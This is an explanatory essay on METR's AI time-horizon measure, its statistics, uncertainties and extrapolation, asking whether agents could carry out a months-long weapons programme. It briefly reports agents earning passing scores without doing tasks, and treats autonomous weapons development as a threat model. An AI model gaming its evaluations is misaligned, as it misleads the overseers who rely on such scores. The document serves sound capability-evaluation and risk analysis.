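# Can AI task-horizon measurements tell us whether AI could run a months-long weapons programme?

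## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to take many steps towards a goal. The best-known measure of what agents can do is the *time horizon*, from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, with about thirty staff. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR began in 2023 as an offshoot of another AI safety organisation. Most of its funding comes from private philanthropy, and it accepts free computing credits, but no money, from the AI companies whose models it tests.

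METR collects tasks, pays skilled people to do most of them while being timed, and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. Agents tend to succeed at the short tasks and fail at the long ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR reads this length off a fitted curve. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, includes a 56-minute task that involves writing a short program to convert data files from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from a handful of example files. An agent with a 50% horizon of about an hour should complete tasks of that length roughly half the time.

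David Rein, one of the paper's authors, explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, why METR measures tasks by human time. Most AI tests judge difficulty by how few people could answer the questions, and by that standard models were already solving olympiad mathematics while they still struggled with jobs not much harder than booking a flight. METR wanted to set expertise aside and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, which Rein tentatively linked to agency in general. That aim makes the measure attractive to anyone who wants to know about long projects. However, the tasks are not a sample of the work in a weapons programme. They are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which Rein said METR chose because its main worries about catastrophic risk centre on those fields, AI developers concentrate on them,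 and a computer can check the results.

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon of any AI model doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, when it stood at around 110 minutes. In February 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an error range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's most recent measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months and notes that the new tasks are far longer and more open-ended than the old ones.

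### From long tasks to weapons programmes

If the trend continues, AI's task horizon will eventually pass a month, then a year. When the graph came out in 2025, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, concluded that on this trend AI would be able to do multi-week tasks within a few years, and about half of all multi-month projects two years after that. Human managers would direct these agents as "digital workers". Todd thought that with a little oversight the agents could probably handle projects of several years too, because such projects can be split into chunks of weeks or months. He also gave reasons for doubt, including that benchmark tasks have to be unusually well defined. The expected dates have since moved closer. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* disputes influential forecasts that AI will complete year-long tasks on its own by next year.

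Weapons were part of the subject from the beginning. Kwa and colleagues open their paper by naming the autonomous development of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as something that sufficiently capable AI could do. Later they write that they cannot rule out catastrophic harm from a system that completes one-month tasks, even if it succeeds only half the time. They stop short of saying that such a system could run a weapons programme. Someone who wants that conclusion needs an argument like this:

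1. The length of task that agents complete half the time doubles every few months.
2. It will go on doubling until it reaches several months of human work.
3. An agent with a horizon of several months can carry out a project of several months.
4. A weapons programme is a project of several months, or at most a few years.

So agents will soon be able to carry out a weapons programme.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which generalises from software to every kind of work and from a task to a project. The premise also uses the word "months" in two senses.

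The same figures can also be used to argue, reassuringly, that no agent can run a weapons programme yet, because horizons are still hours or days and a programme takes months. This argument relies on the converse of premise 3, that *only* an agent with a horizon of several months can carry out a project of several months. It treats a long horizon as necessary, whereas the alarming argument treats it as sufficient, so either argument could be wrong while the other was right.

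### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A horizon figure can be read as a *lower bound*, meaning that AI can already do at least this much, or as an *upper bound*, meaning that AI cannot yet do more than this. People at AI companies and in governments who decide what safeguards a new model needs want both. If a lower bound shows that the model can already do something dangerous, safeguards have to be in place before release. An upper bound is a reason to hold off on heavy safeguards, which cost money and get in the way of legitimate users. Trusting a wrong upper bound is the worse mistake, because it can lead to a dangerous capability being released without safeguards, whereas a wrong lower bound leads to safeguards that weren't needed.

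OpenAI made both kinds of judgement about its GPT-6.2 models in November 2026. It rated them "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, which is a claim that their ability has reached a certain level. It did not rate them "Critical", a decision that rests on a claim that they have not reached a higher level. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the models deserved "Critical" but was not confident that they didn't. His uncertainty is about the upper bound, and further proof of what the models can do would remove it only by showing that they had reached "Critical".

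A horizon measured on test tasks is not a lower bound for real work if the tests are easier than that work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range and 35% of those in the four-to-eight-hour range. Eight months earlier, METR had estimated an earlier model's horizon at 12 hours. OpenAI and METR counted hours differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, if 12 hours were a lower bound for research work in general, agents should complete well over half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The gap is wider for tasks less like software work. A METR note on the measure's limits (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by sight, and puts one 2025 model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

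An upper bound fails for other reasons. The test may run out of hard tasks. Lee observes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems METR had, which left METR with little to cap the estimate. The work may also suit agents better than the test does. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she joined METR, Cotra (2026) cites agents that had produced a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into machine instructions), either of which would take a person working alone weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. Cotra attributes this to the jobs' extremely precise specifications.

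Routine testing errors can produce both false passes and misleading failures. Agents sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, which inflates the lower bound unless METR's reviewers catch it. An agent can also fail because its tools were badly set up or because it reached its text limit, and such a failure isn't evidence of the model's limits. METR checks for both kinds of error before it publishes a number.

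### Human working time, running time and calendar time

A 12-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task by the time a human expert would need to do it. In a 2026 note, METR describes it as the amount of "serial human labor" that an agent can replace half the time, where "serial" means one step after another, as a single person would work. The most common misreading is that the agent can work unattended for 12 hours, which METR rejects outright.

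An agent's own running time is a separate quantity. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they write code more quickly, take fewer steps and look fewer things up. For example, an agent that worked four times as fast as a person would finish a 12-hour task in three hours. A long run also doesn't imply a long horizon. An agent could spend a week sorting documents that would each take a person a minute, without showing whether it could do an hour of connected work.

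Calendar time is the total time a project takes from start to finish, including nights, weekends and waiting. If a project stops for eight weeks until a supplier delivers a machine, those weeks may contain only an hour of human work, mostly phone calls. A faster agent would finish that work sooner, but the machine would still take eight weeks to arrive.

Premise 3 uses "months" in two senses. A six-month horizon would mean six months of human working time, but when people say that a programme took six months, they nearly always mean calendar time, which could include anywhere from a few hundred hours of labour to many thousands. A programme's duration is therefore a poor guide to the horizon it would require, and relying on it could produce an estimate that is too high or too low.

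METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people who are new to the problem, whom it compares to new hires or freelance contractors. A month-long task on METR's scale would therefore usually take less than a month for someone who already knew the project.

### Tasks, programmes and the 167-hour month

METR defines a task as a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. It therefore counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one thousand-hour task. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

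A programme, by contrast, consists of many tasks that depend on one another, usually with several people, outside suppliers and physical work, over months or years. Lee notes that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and that goals shift as people work. In a 2026 note, METR calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught" because the tasks it had used up to then were all self-contained, whereas most months-long work that people do is collaborative. A three-year horizon could mean that the agent could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job with no feedback. METR concludes that there is no right answer, because none of its tasks involved a continuing exchange with a person.

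Cotra thinks the distinction may favour the agents. A one-hour debugging job is very hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project divides fairly well, and a project of several person-years almost has to be divided. She describes most large software projects as bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If that were strictly true, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others carrying out the pieces. She doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from a sense of the whole that a list of assignments doesn't capture. She suggests that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that sense might itself be a two-month task.

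Comparing any of this with a horizon requires converting months to hours. Kwa and colleagues count a month as about 167 working hours, one-twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. They chose one month as their reference point partly because new employees begin to be useful after about that long, so an agent with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up the background to a job as a new employee does.

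At that rate, six months of one person's work is about 1,000 hours. Six months of work by a team of ten is about 10,000 hours, or five years of labour for one person. Speed would not be the obstacle for an agent. Running day and night at four times human pace, it would finish 10,000 hours of human work in about 104 days, provided it could do all of the work and never had to wait.

The ten-person programme may not require a 10,000-hour horizon, because the ten people work in parallel. In six months of ordinary hours, a chain of steps that each depend on the one before can't run much beyond 1,000 hours. If the work divides as cleanly as Cotra's extreme case supposes, an 80-hour horizon might be enough, though the agent dividing the work might need more than 300 hours. Horizons of 80 and 10,000 hours are about seven doublings apart, which is a little over two years of progress if the horizon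 doubles every four months and about four years if it doubles every seven. Whether a particular programme needs a horizon closer to 80 hours or to 10,000 depends on how far its work can be split.

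## How the time horizon is calculated and how exact it is

Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours would have to grow nearly sevenfold to reach 80 hours and more than 800-fold to reach 10,000. If the 12-hour figure is wrong by a factor of two, that matters a good deal for the smaller gap but very little for the larger one. METR and several outside researchers have tried to work out how wrong the figure could be, which depends on how METR calculates it.

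### Timing people and running agents

METR starts by giving every agent the same fixed set of tasks, called a task suite. Most of the horizons published in 2026 come from a suite called Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which has 228 tasks. According to Alexander Barry's March 2026 note for METR on the assumptions behind the measure, 66 are very short tasks (some take a person only seconds), 157 come from a collection called HCAST, and five are machine-learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench. No task is longer than 30 hours. METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private so that models are less likely to have seen them in training.

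The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, reports that a typical task gets about four human attempts. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which means multiplying the *n* times together and taking the *n*th root. If three people finish in 1, 4 and 16 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 7. The geometric mean keeps one slow worker from dominating the result, and it suits data in which people's times differ by multiples, such as two or four times as long.

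METR has no usable human time for 29% of the tasks, because either nobody attempted the task or too few people succeeded. For these, a researcher estimates how long the task would take a person, sometimes with an expert's help. Estimates are most common among the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring today's agents. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that are eight hours or longer.

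Next, METR tries the model on a small separate set of tasks to choose suitable tools and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. It then gives the agent six independent runs at each task in the main suite, with limits on time and on how much text the model can process. A scoring program marks each run as a pass or a fail. To catch passes gained by cheating, METR searches the runs with language models, with keywords and by hand, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score.

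### Fitting the curve

By this point METR has a long list of passes and fails, each with a human time attached. It assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, along an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^k)

Here p(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t. T50 is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals T50, the fraction t/T50 is 1, so p is one half whatever the value of k. For p to be 80%, (t/T50)^k has to equal one quarter, which gives an 80% horizon of

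T80 = T50 / 4^(1/k)

For each agent, METR finds the values of T50 and k that make the observed passes and fails most likely. It gives less weight to tasks that belong to large families of similar tasks. A family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times as much.

Some invented results show how this works. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at tasks of each of four lengths:

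| Human time | Successes out of 20 | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 18 | 9 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 15 | 3 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 10 | 1 to 1 |
| 16 hours | 5 | 1 to 3 |

The odds of success fall by a factor of three each time the task gets four times longer. METR's formula gives those odds as (T50/t)^k, where t is the task's length and T50 is the 50% horizon, so 4^k must equal 3 and k is about 0.79. The 50% horizon is 4 hours. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is 4 hours divided by 4^(1/0.79), or about 42 minutes. These results lie exactly on one curve, but real results scatter widely around it.

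Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon even more for a real model. By Barry's figures, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is around 70 minutes, about a tenth of its 50% horizon.

METR chose this curve for convenience, and nothing known about how AI models work requires it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematics problems, similarly treats its fitted horizons as summaries of one benchmark. Those horizons would change with a different human baseline or family of tasks.

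Agents tend to pass some tasks near their 50% horizon on every run and fail others on every run. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, passed every run on roughly a third of the tasks and failed every run on another third. The outcome varied from run to run on the remaining third. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset: in 83% of cases, all of an agent's runs at a task ended the same way. If each run were an independent draw from METR's curve, that figure would be about 60%. An agent that fails a task once will therefore usually fail it again, so letting it retry helps less than it would if every attempt had a 50% chance of success.

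### The measured horizons

METR publishes an interval with each horizon to show how much the result depends on which tasks and runs it used. To calculate the interval, METR randomly samples task families, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks, allowing repeats at each step. It fits the curve to that sample, repeats the process many times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

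| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h | 13 |

The first four rows come from METR's announcement of TH1.1, and the last comes from Lee. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting, an extra term that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the table's figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little high.

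Opus 4.6 has by far the widest interval. When the 12-hour figure began to circulate, METR's David Rein wrote on Twitter: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Including more long tasks narrows the interval. METR's first suite, TH1, had 170 tasks, of which only 14 took eight hours or more. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 21 hours on TH1 to 12 on TH1.1, which has more long tasks. But GPT-5's horizon also rose by 55% between the two suites, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, even though TH1.1 kept 155 of the 170 original tasks. METR thinks this is probably because the added tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty. Neither suite is the correct one, because nobody has defined the full population of software tasks that METR is supposed to be sampling.

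In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on TH1.1. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives the model's time horizon as roughly 16 hours. That is the upper limit of what the suite can measure, so the safest reading is "at least about 16 hours".

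### How far the number moves under other assumptions

METR's intervals account for chance variation in which tasks and runs went into the calculation, but not for the choice of curve or any errors in the human times, both of which Barry examined.

A logistic curve implies almost certain success at very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail tasks that should take seconds. These failures flatten the fitted curve, which lowers a strong model's 80% horizon but raises its 50% horizon. A strong model can therefore get a lower 50% horizon by making fewer mistakes, which is awkward for a measure of ability. Barry tested this by altering Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

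Barry also tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A version of METR's own curve that gives every agent the same k made the best predictions for task families left out of the fitting.

A handful of tasks can change the result just as much. When Barry removed the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing the RE-Bench problems, on several of which Opus 4.6 had done far better than its predecessor. Simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the answers, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. Barry suspects that the model is good at optimisation problems, and that a few such problems strongly affect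 the estimate because the suite has so few long tasks.

Barry is least sure of the human times. He estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. These errors inflate the horizons, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times came out too high by chance, and agents that pass them get too much credit. Barry tried to correct for this by adding artificial noise to the task lengths, measuring how much it inflated the horizons, and extrapolating back to a dataset with no noise. This gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. He warns against relying on that figure, because adding as much noise as the data already contained sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes more than doubled it.

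By contrast, METR's practice of dropping failed human attempts makes its time horizons too short. If two people finish a task in three hours and two others give up after eight, METR records the task as three hours long, which plainly understates how hard it is for a typical professional. When ErnestScribbler (2026) took failed attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the horizons rose by 28 to 47%. Barry did not make this adjustment, so his downward corrections and ErnestScribbler's upward one may partly offset each other.

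ErnestScribbler also included the uncertainty in human times when calculating the final result, which widened the intervals by only 14%. That calculation treats the errors as random. A systematic error, with METR's testers all unusually fast or all unusually slow, could change the results much more. If it were as large as the typical difference between two people, it would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin thinks such a bias is likely because METR relied on a very small sample drawn from its own peers. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about how soon AI might replace knowledge workers.

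That goes too far, at least as an objection to the timing, because a factor of 2.3 is a little more than one doubling of the horizon. The same shift would apply to every model, so the ranking of models and the rate of growth would not change. It would matter more if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are, which would distort the trend itself. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without data that METR has not released.

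Barry's lowest adjusted figure for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours 9 minutes, which combines the noise correction, the private tasks alone and a slightly altered curve. METR's published interval also starts at about five hours, so five hours is a fairly reliable lower bound at 50% success on software tasks like METR's. Lowering it to around two hours would also require assuming that the people METR timed were unusually slow.

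### Equal multiples of time and equal steps in difficulty

METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 takes up the same height as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This encourages readers to see the two rises as equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether they are equal.

They used item-response theory, a family of methods that exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of pupils from the same set of answers. A task counts as difficult if even strong agents fail it, and an agent counts as able if it passes difficult tasks. Each of the 228 tasks therefore gets a difficulty score based largely on which agents passed it. The statistical model uses human time only to predict that score, and the relationship between the two can curve to fit the data. In METR's formula, difficulty must rise by the same amount every time the human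 time doubles.

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks in METR's suite hardly get more difficult for AI as the time humans need rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly in step with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement in ability than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their two statistical models predicted held-out results better than METR's method on all twelve measures they used, mainly because they gave better estimates for the GPT-4 generation of AI models, whose horizons were in the 2-to-30-minute range. For the strongest agents, their curves nearly match METR's.

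This criticism does little to weaken current figures, but it may weaken figures for longer tasks, because nobody has shown that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect that it does. Difficulty could level off again, for instance if a two-month software project is little harder for an agent than a two-week one. A modest gain in ability would then raise the horizon from weeks to months. Difficulty could also rise more steeply, in which case the horizon would barely move even as agents steadily improved. A straight-line fit to today's tasks would not predict either change.

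Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmark scores in general are good evidence about which of two models is better but poor evidence about how much better it is. A small difference in score could reflect a large difference in capability or almost none. Time horizons were meant to avoid this problem by using hours, a unit with a meaning outside the test. They avoid it only partly, because how much difficulty an extra hour adds has to be measured again for each new range of tasks.

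### Why a saturated suite can support a lower bound and no upper bound

A task suite is saturated when the best agents pass nearly everything in it. Suppose the longest tasks in the invented suite above still take 16 hours, and a new agent passes 15 out of 20 of them, for odds of 3 to 1. By METR's formula, its 50% horizon is 16 × 3^(1/k) hours. That is 64 hours if k is 0.79, as before, 32 hours if success falls off twice as steeply, and 256 hours if it falls off half as steeply. The agent's results on these 16-hour tasks are the same in all three cases, so the estimate depends on k, which has to come from its results on shorter tasks. Success may not keep falling at the same rate past 16 hours.

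In each case the agent passed most of the 16-hour tasks, and results from later, harder tests can't change that. Setting an upper bound requires tasks that the agent fails, and a saturated suite has very few of them. If the agent passed every task, any sufficiently long horizon would fit its results. This is why the top of Opus 4.6's interval is 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task in TH1.1, while the bottom is within a range where METR has plenty of tasks.

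Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that talk of a broken benchmark is overblown, because METR's suite is exhausted only at a 50% success rate and still has plenty of room at 80% or 95%. He has a point about 80%, since Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours, well within the range of METR's tasks. The 80% horizon is the better number for deciding whether to rely on an agent at work, but it also shifts most with the choice of curve. METR has few tasks suitable for measuring still higher success rates. It explains that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

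Someone worried about weapons has reason to look at low success rates too. Lewis observes that for some kinds of work, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative. The same could be true of a catastrophic project that someone can attempt repeatedly. METR's formula can estimate the task length at which a model would succeed 10% of the time. With Barry's figures for Opus 4.6, that length is almost 500 hours, or about three months of human work. There is no evidence that Opus 4.6 completes a tenth of three-month tasks, but METR's data can't rule it out either, because METR has never given the model a task even a tenth that long.

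One way around the ceiling is to infer the horizon from other tests. Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's internal capability index, a score that combines many benchmarks, to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam explains that such estimates rely on a rule of thumb drawn from the models METR has measured, whose horizons doubled with about every five points on a similar index. Any errors in those measured horizons therefore carry over into Todd's figure, which also assumes that the rule holds above the range in which anyone has checked it.

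METR has responded with TH2, the harder suite used for the November 2026 measurements by Kinniment and colleagues. Long tasks that agents fail would restore the evidence needed for an upper bound. But it is hard to know how long those tasks take people, and Newsroom America describes the human times for the added tasks as estimates. Three timed attempts at a 160-hour task require 480 hours of skilled work even if everyone succeeds, so there is a strong reason to estimate instead. If estimates for such tasks are as imprecise as Barry found in TH1.1, a task labelled as 160 hours could easily take a person anywhere from 40 to 640 hours.

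## Projecting the trend to projects of months

The second premise of the alarming argument is that the horizon will go on doubling until it reaches several months of human work. If the doubling time stays constant, one formula gives the date:

waiting time = doubling time × log2(target horizon / present horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the two horizons. Going from 40 hours to 160 hours takes two doublings, or 14 months at seven months per doubling.

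The table below projects forward from December 2026, starting with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the top of Todd's estimate for the most powerful models available in late 2026. It uses two doubling times, the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 and the seven months in METR's original paper.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months | Wait at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
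| One person for a month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months (summer 2027) | 14 months (early 2028) |
| One person for six months (1,000 hours) | 4.6 | 17 months (spring 2028) | 33 months (summer 2029) |
| Ten people for a year (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | 32 months (summer 2029) | 63 months (early 2032) |

These waits are for an agent that succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons and doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207. At the faster pace that gave a 17-month wait for the 50% horizon, an 80% horizon starting at 8 hours (a fifth of 40) would reach 1,000 hours in 25 months. If the 80% horizon is only a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it is on METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, the wait would be 29 months.

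The last row treats a team's work as a single task, as if one person had to do all ten years of it. Few real tasks are like that. Cotra can think of hardly any that are year-long by nature, except perhaps a mathematician's year spent on one hard conjecture. One of her colleagues at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need. On that scale the ten-person year counts as 2,000 working hours at most, and the wait at the faster pace drops from 32 months to about 20. (The 40-hour starting point would need remeasuring too, though probably by less, since short tasks are hard to share out.)

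An error in today's horizon changes every wait in the table by the same amount. If the horizon is really 20 hours, each wait grows by one doubling time. When it announced the 2025 paper, METR emphasised that even a tenfold error in the measurements would change arrival dates by only about two years. At 3.6 months per doubling, the change would be about one year. An error in the doubling time changes each wait in proportion to its length, so it most affects forecasts about the longest projects.

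### How fast the horizon has been doubling

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues got 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. They trusted this slope more than any single horizon, because unusually easy or hard tasks raise or lower all the models' horizons together, which affects the slope less.

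They extend that line to forecast a one-month horizon on software tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Elsewhere the paper ends the range at mid-2030, with a central estimate of mid-2029. Using only the seven models from 2024 and 2025 brought the central estimate forward to around 2027, but that is a small sample, and they have little confidence in the result. They also say that these ranges leave out most of their uncertainty, which is about whether the trend will change and whether it applies to real work.

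METR recalculated the doubling time when it introduced TH1.1. The last column of the next table applies the formula to the step from 40 to 1,000 hours.

| Models included | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 | Wait for 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 30 months on either suite |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 25 months on TH1, 20 on TH1.1 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 months on TH1, 14 on TH1.1 |

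Leaving out the models from before 2024 cuts the doubling time on TH1 nearly in half, even with the same tasks. Changing the task mix has a smaller effect. METR explains that the shifts in individual models' horizons between the two suites made the trend line steeper. The agreement in the first row means less than it seems to, because METR had no TH1.1 results for the three oldest models and reused their TH1 scores.

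The estimated doubling time can vary widely between benchmarks. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real open-source software, and found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from the same period. They suspect that the SWE-bench annotators underestimated how long the easiest tasks take, which would make weaker models' time horizons look too short and growth look too fast.

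Random errors in the human times make little difference by comparison. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, including those that changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The method of calculating horizons also does not build in exponential growth, because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, it does not use release dates. In criticising the scale, they do not challenge the growth itself.

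The November 2026 figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between TH1.1's results for models since 2023 and since 2024. Whether to prefer it to the long-run figure of seven months depends on whether the change in AI development around 2024 was permanent. If it was, the older models are a poor guide to the future, but if it was a temporary burst, they may be the better guide.

### Reasons to expect a slower or a faster pace

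A LessWrong post from early 2026, *METR time horizons*, argues that the recent faster growth is a temporary burst. Horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. The post attributes much of the change to reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model attempt many problems and strengthens whatever led to success. When this training used only a small share of a company's computing power, the company could multiply it cheaply. Once it takes up a large share, another tenfold increase requires buying far more chips. The post's best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 and horizons would return to doubling every seven months.

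If the fast pace lasted one more year and the doubling time then returned to seven months, a 1,000-hour horizon would arrive in about 21 months and a 20,000-hour horizon in about 51. A late slowdown would therefore delay the 1,000-hour horizon only a little, because most of the doublings needed to reach it would already have happened.

The post also discusses cost as a longer-term limit. Companies have made much of their progress by buying more computing power, and further increases at the same rate after about 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Kwa and colleagues likewise thought that limits on computing power could slow the trend, with better algorithms making up part of the loss. They also expected that training models specifically to be good agents and using AI to do AI research would speed the trend up.

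Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, expected growth to speed up from the start. In a comment reposted under METR's announcement (2025), he suggested that each doubling might take 10% less calendar time than the one before. If the next doubling took 3.6 months, the one after it would take 3.24. Compared with a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 1,000 hours in 14 months instead of 17, and 20,000 hours in 22 months instead of 32. The doubling times would never total more than 36 months, so the horizon would become infinite in three years. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the horizon would be infinite for an agent that could do every task people can do, at any length. But Kokotajlo's 10% is a guess, and the dates depend heavily on it.

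The best evidence for a faster pace comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026, which The Indian Express summarises in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, attributed most of it to AI's help with research, and saw no significant bottleneck ahead. If a fixed number of index points still corresponds to one doubling of the horizon, the doubling time at Anthropic has nearly halved.

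Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so outsiders can't check the most important claim about the future. Naam says part of the rise was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increases in spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. The 3.6-month figure may already include some of the speed-up, in which case shortening it further would count the same progress twice.

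The slowdown had not shown up in METR's doubling time by November 2026. Naam does see slow growth in data from OpenAI's research work, where the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew much less between June and October than METR's trend would imply. But OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. Agents may be improving at hard tasks faster than they are eliminating occasional failures on easy ones.

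### Projecting past the longest test

The formula works for any target, including those for which nobody has data. A one-month task is more than five times as long as the longest task in TH1.1, and a 1,000-hour task is more than thirty times as long.

Timing people on many month-long tasks would be too expensive. METR's first suite used about 2,500 hours of human work across more than 800 attempts. Timing three people on each of five one-month tasks would take about as many hours. The total would probably be twice that, because METR needs successful attempts to set a task's time, and only about half of the attempts at its longer tasks succeeded.

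For six-month tasks, the time needed to measure a human baseline also becomes an obstacle. A person working ordinary hours would take six months to finish one. If the best horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will more than triple in that time, and METR will have a baseline for models that newer ones have replaced. METR could hire more people to time more tasks at once, but each attempt would still take six months.

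Even with perfect baselines, the numbers on the vertical axis might not mean what they mean now. Gregory Lewis's objection that capability has no good y-axis is most serious here. If he is right, a straight line on METR's chart is straight partly because of the unit METR chose, and it may bend if the same models are plotted in another unit that keeps them in the same order.

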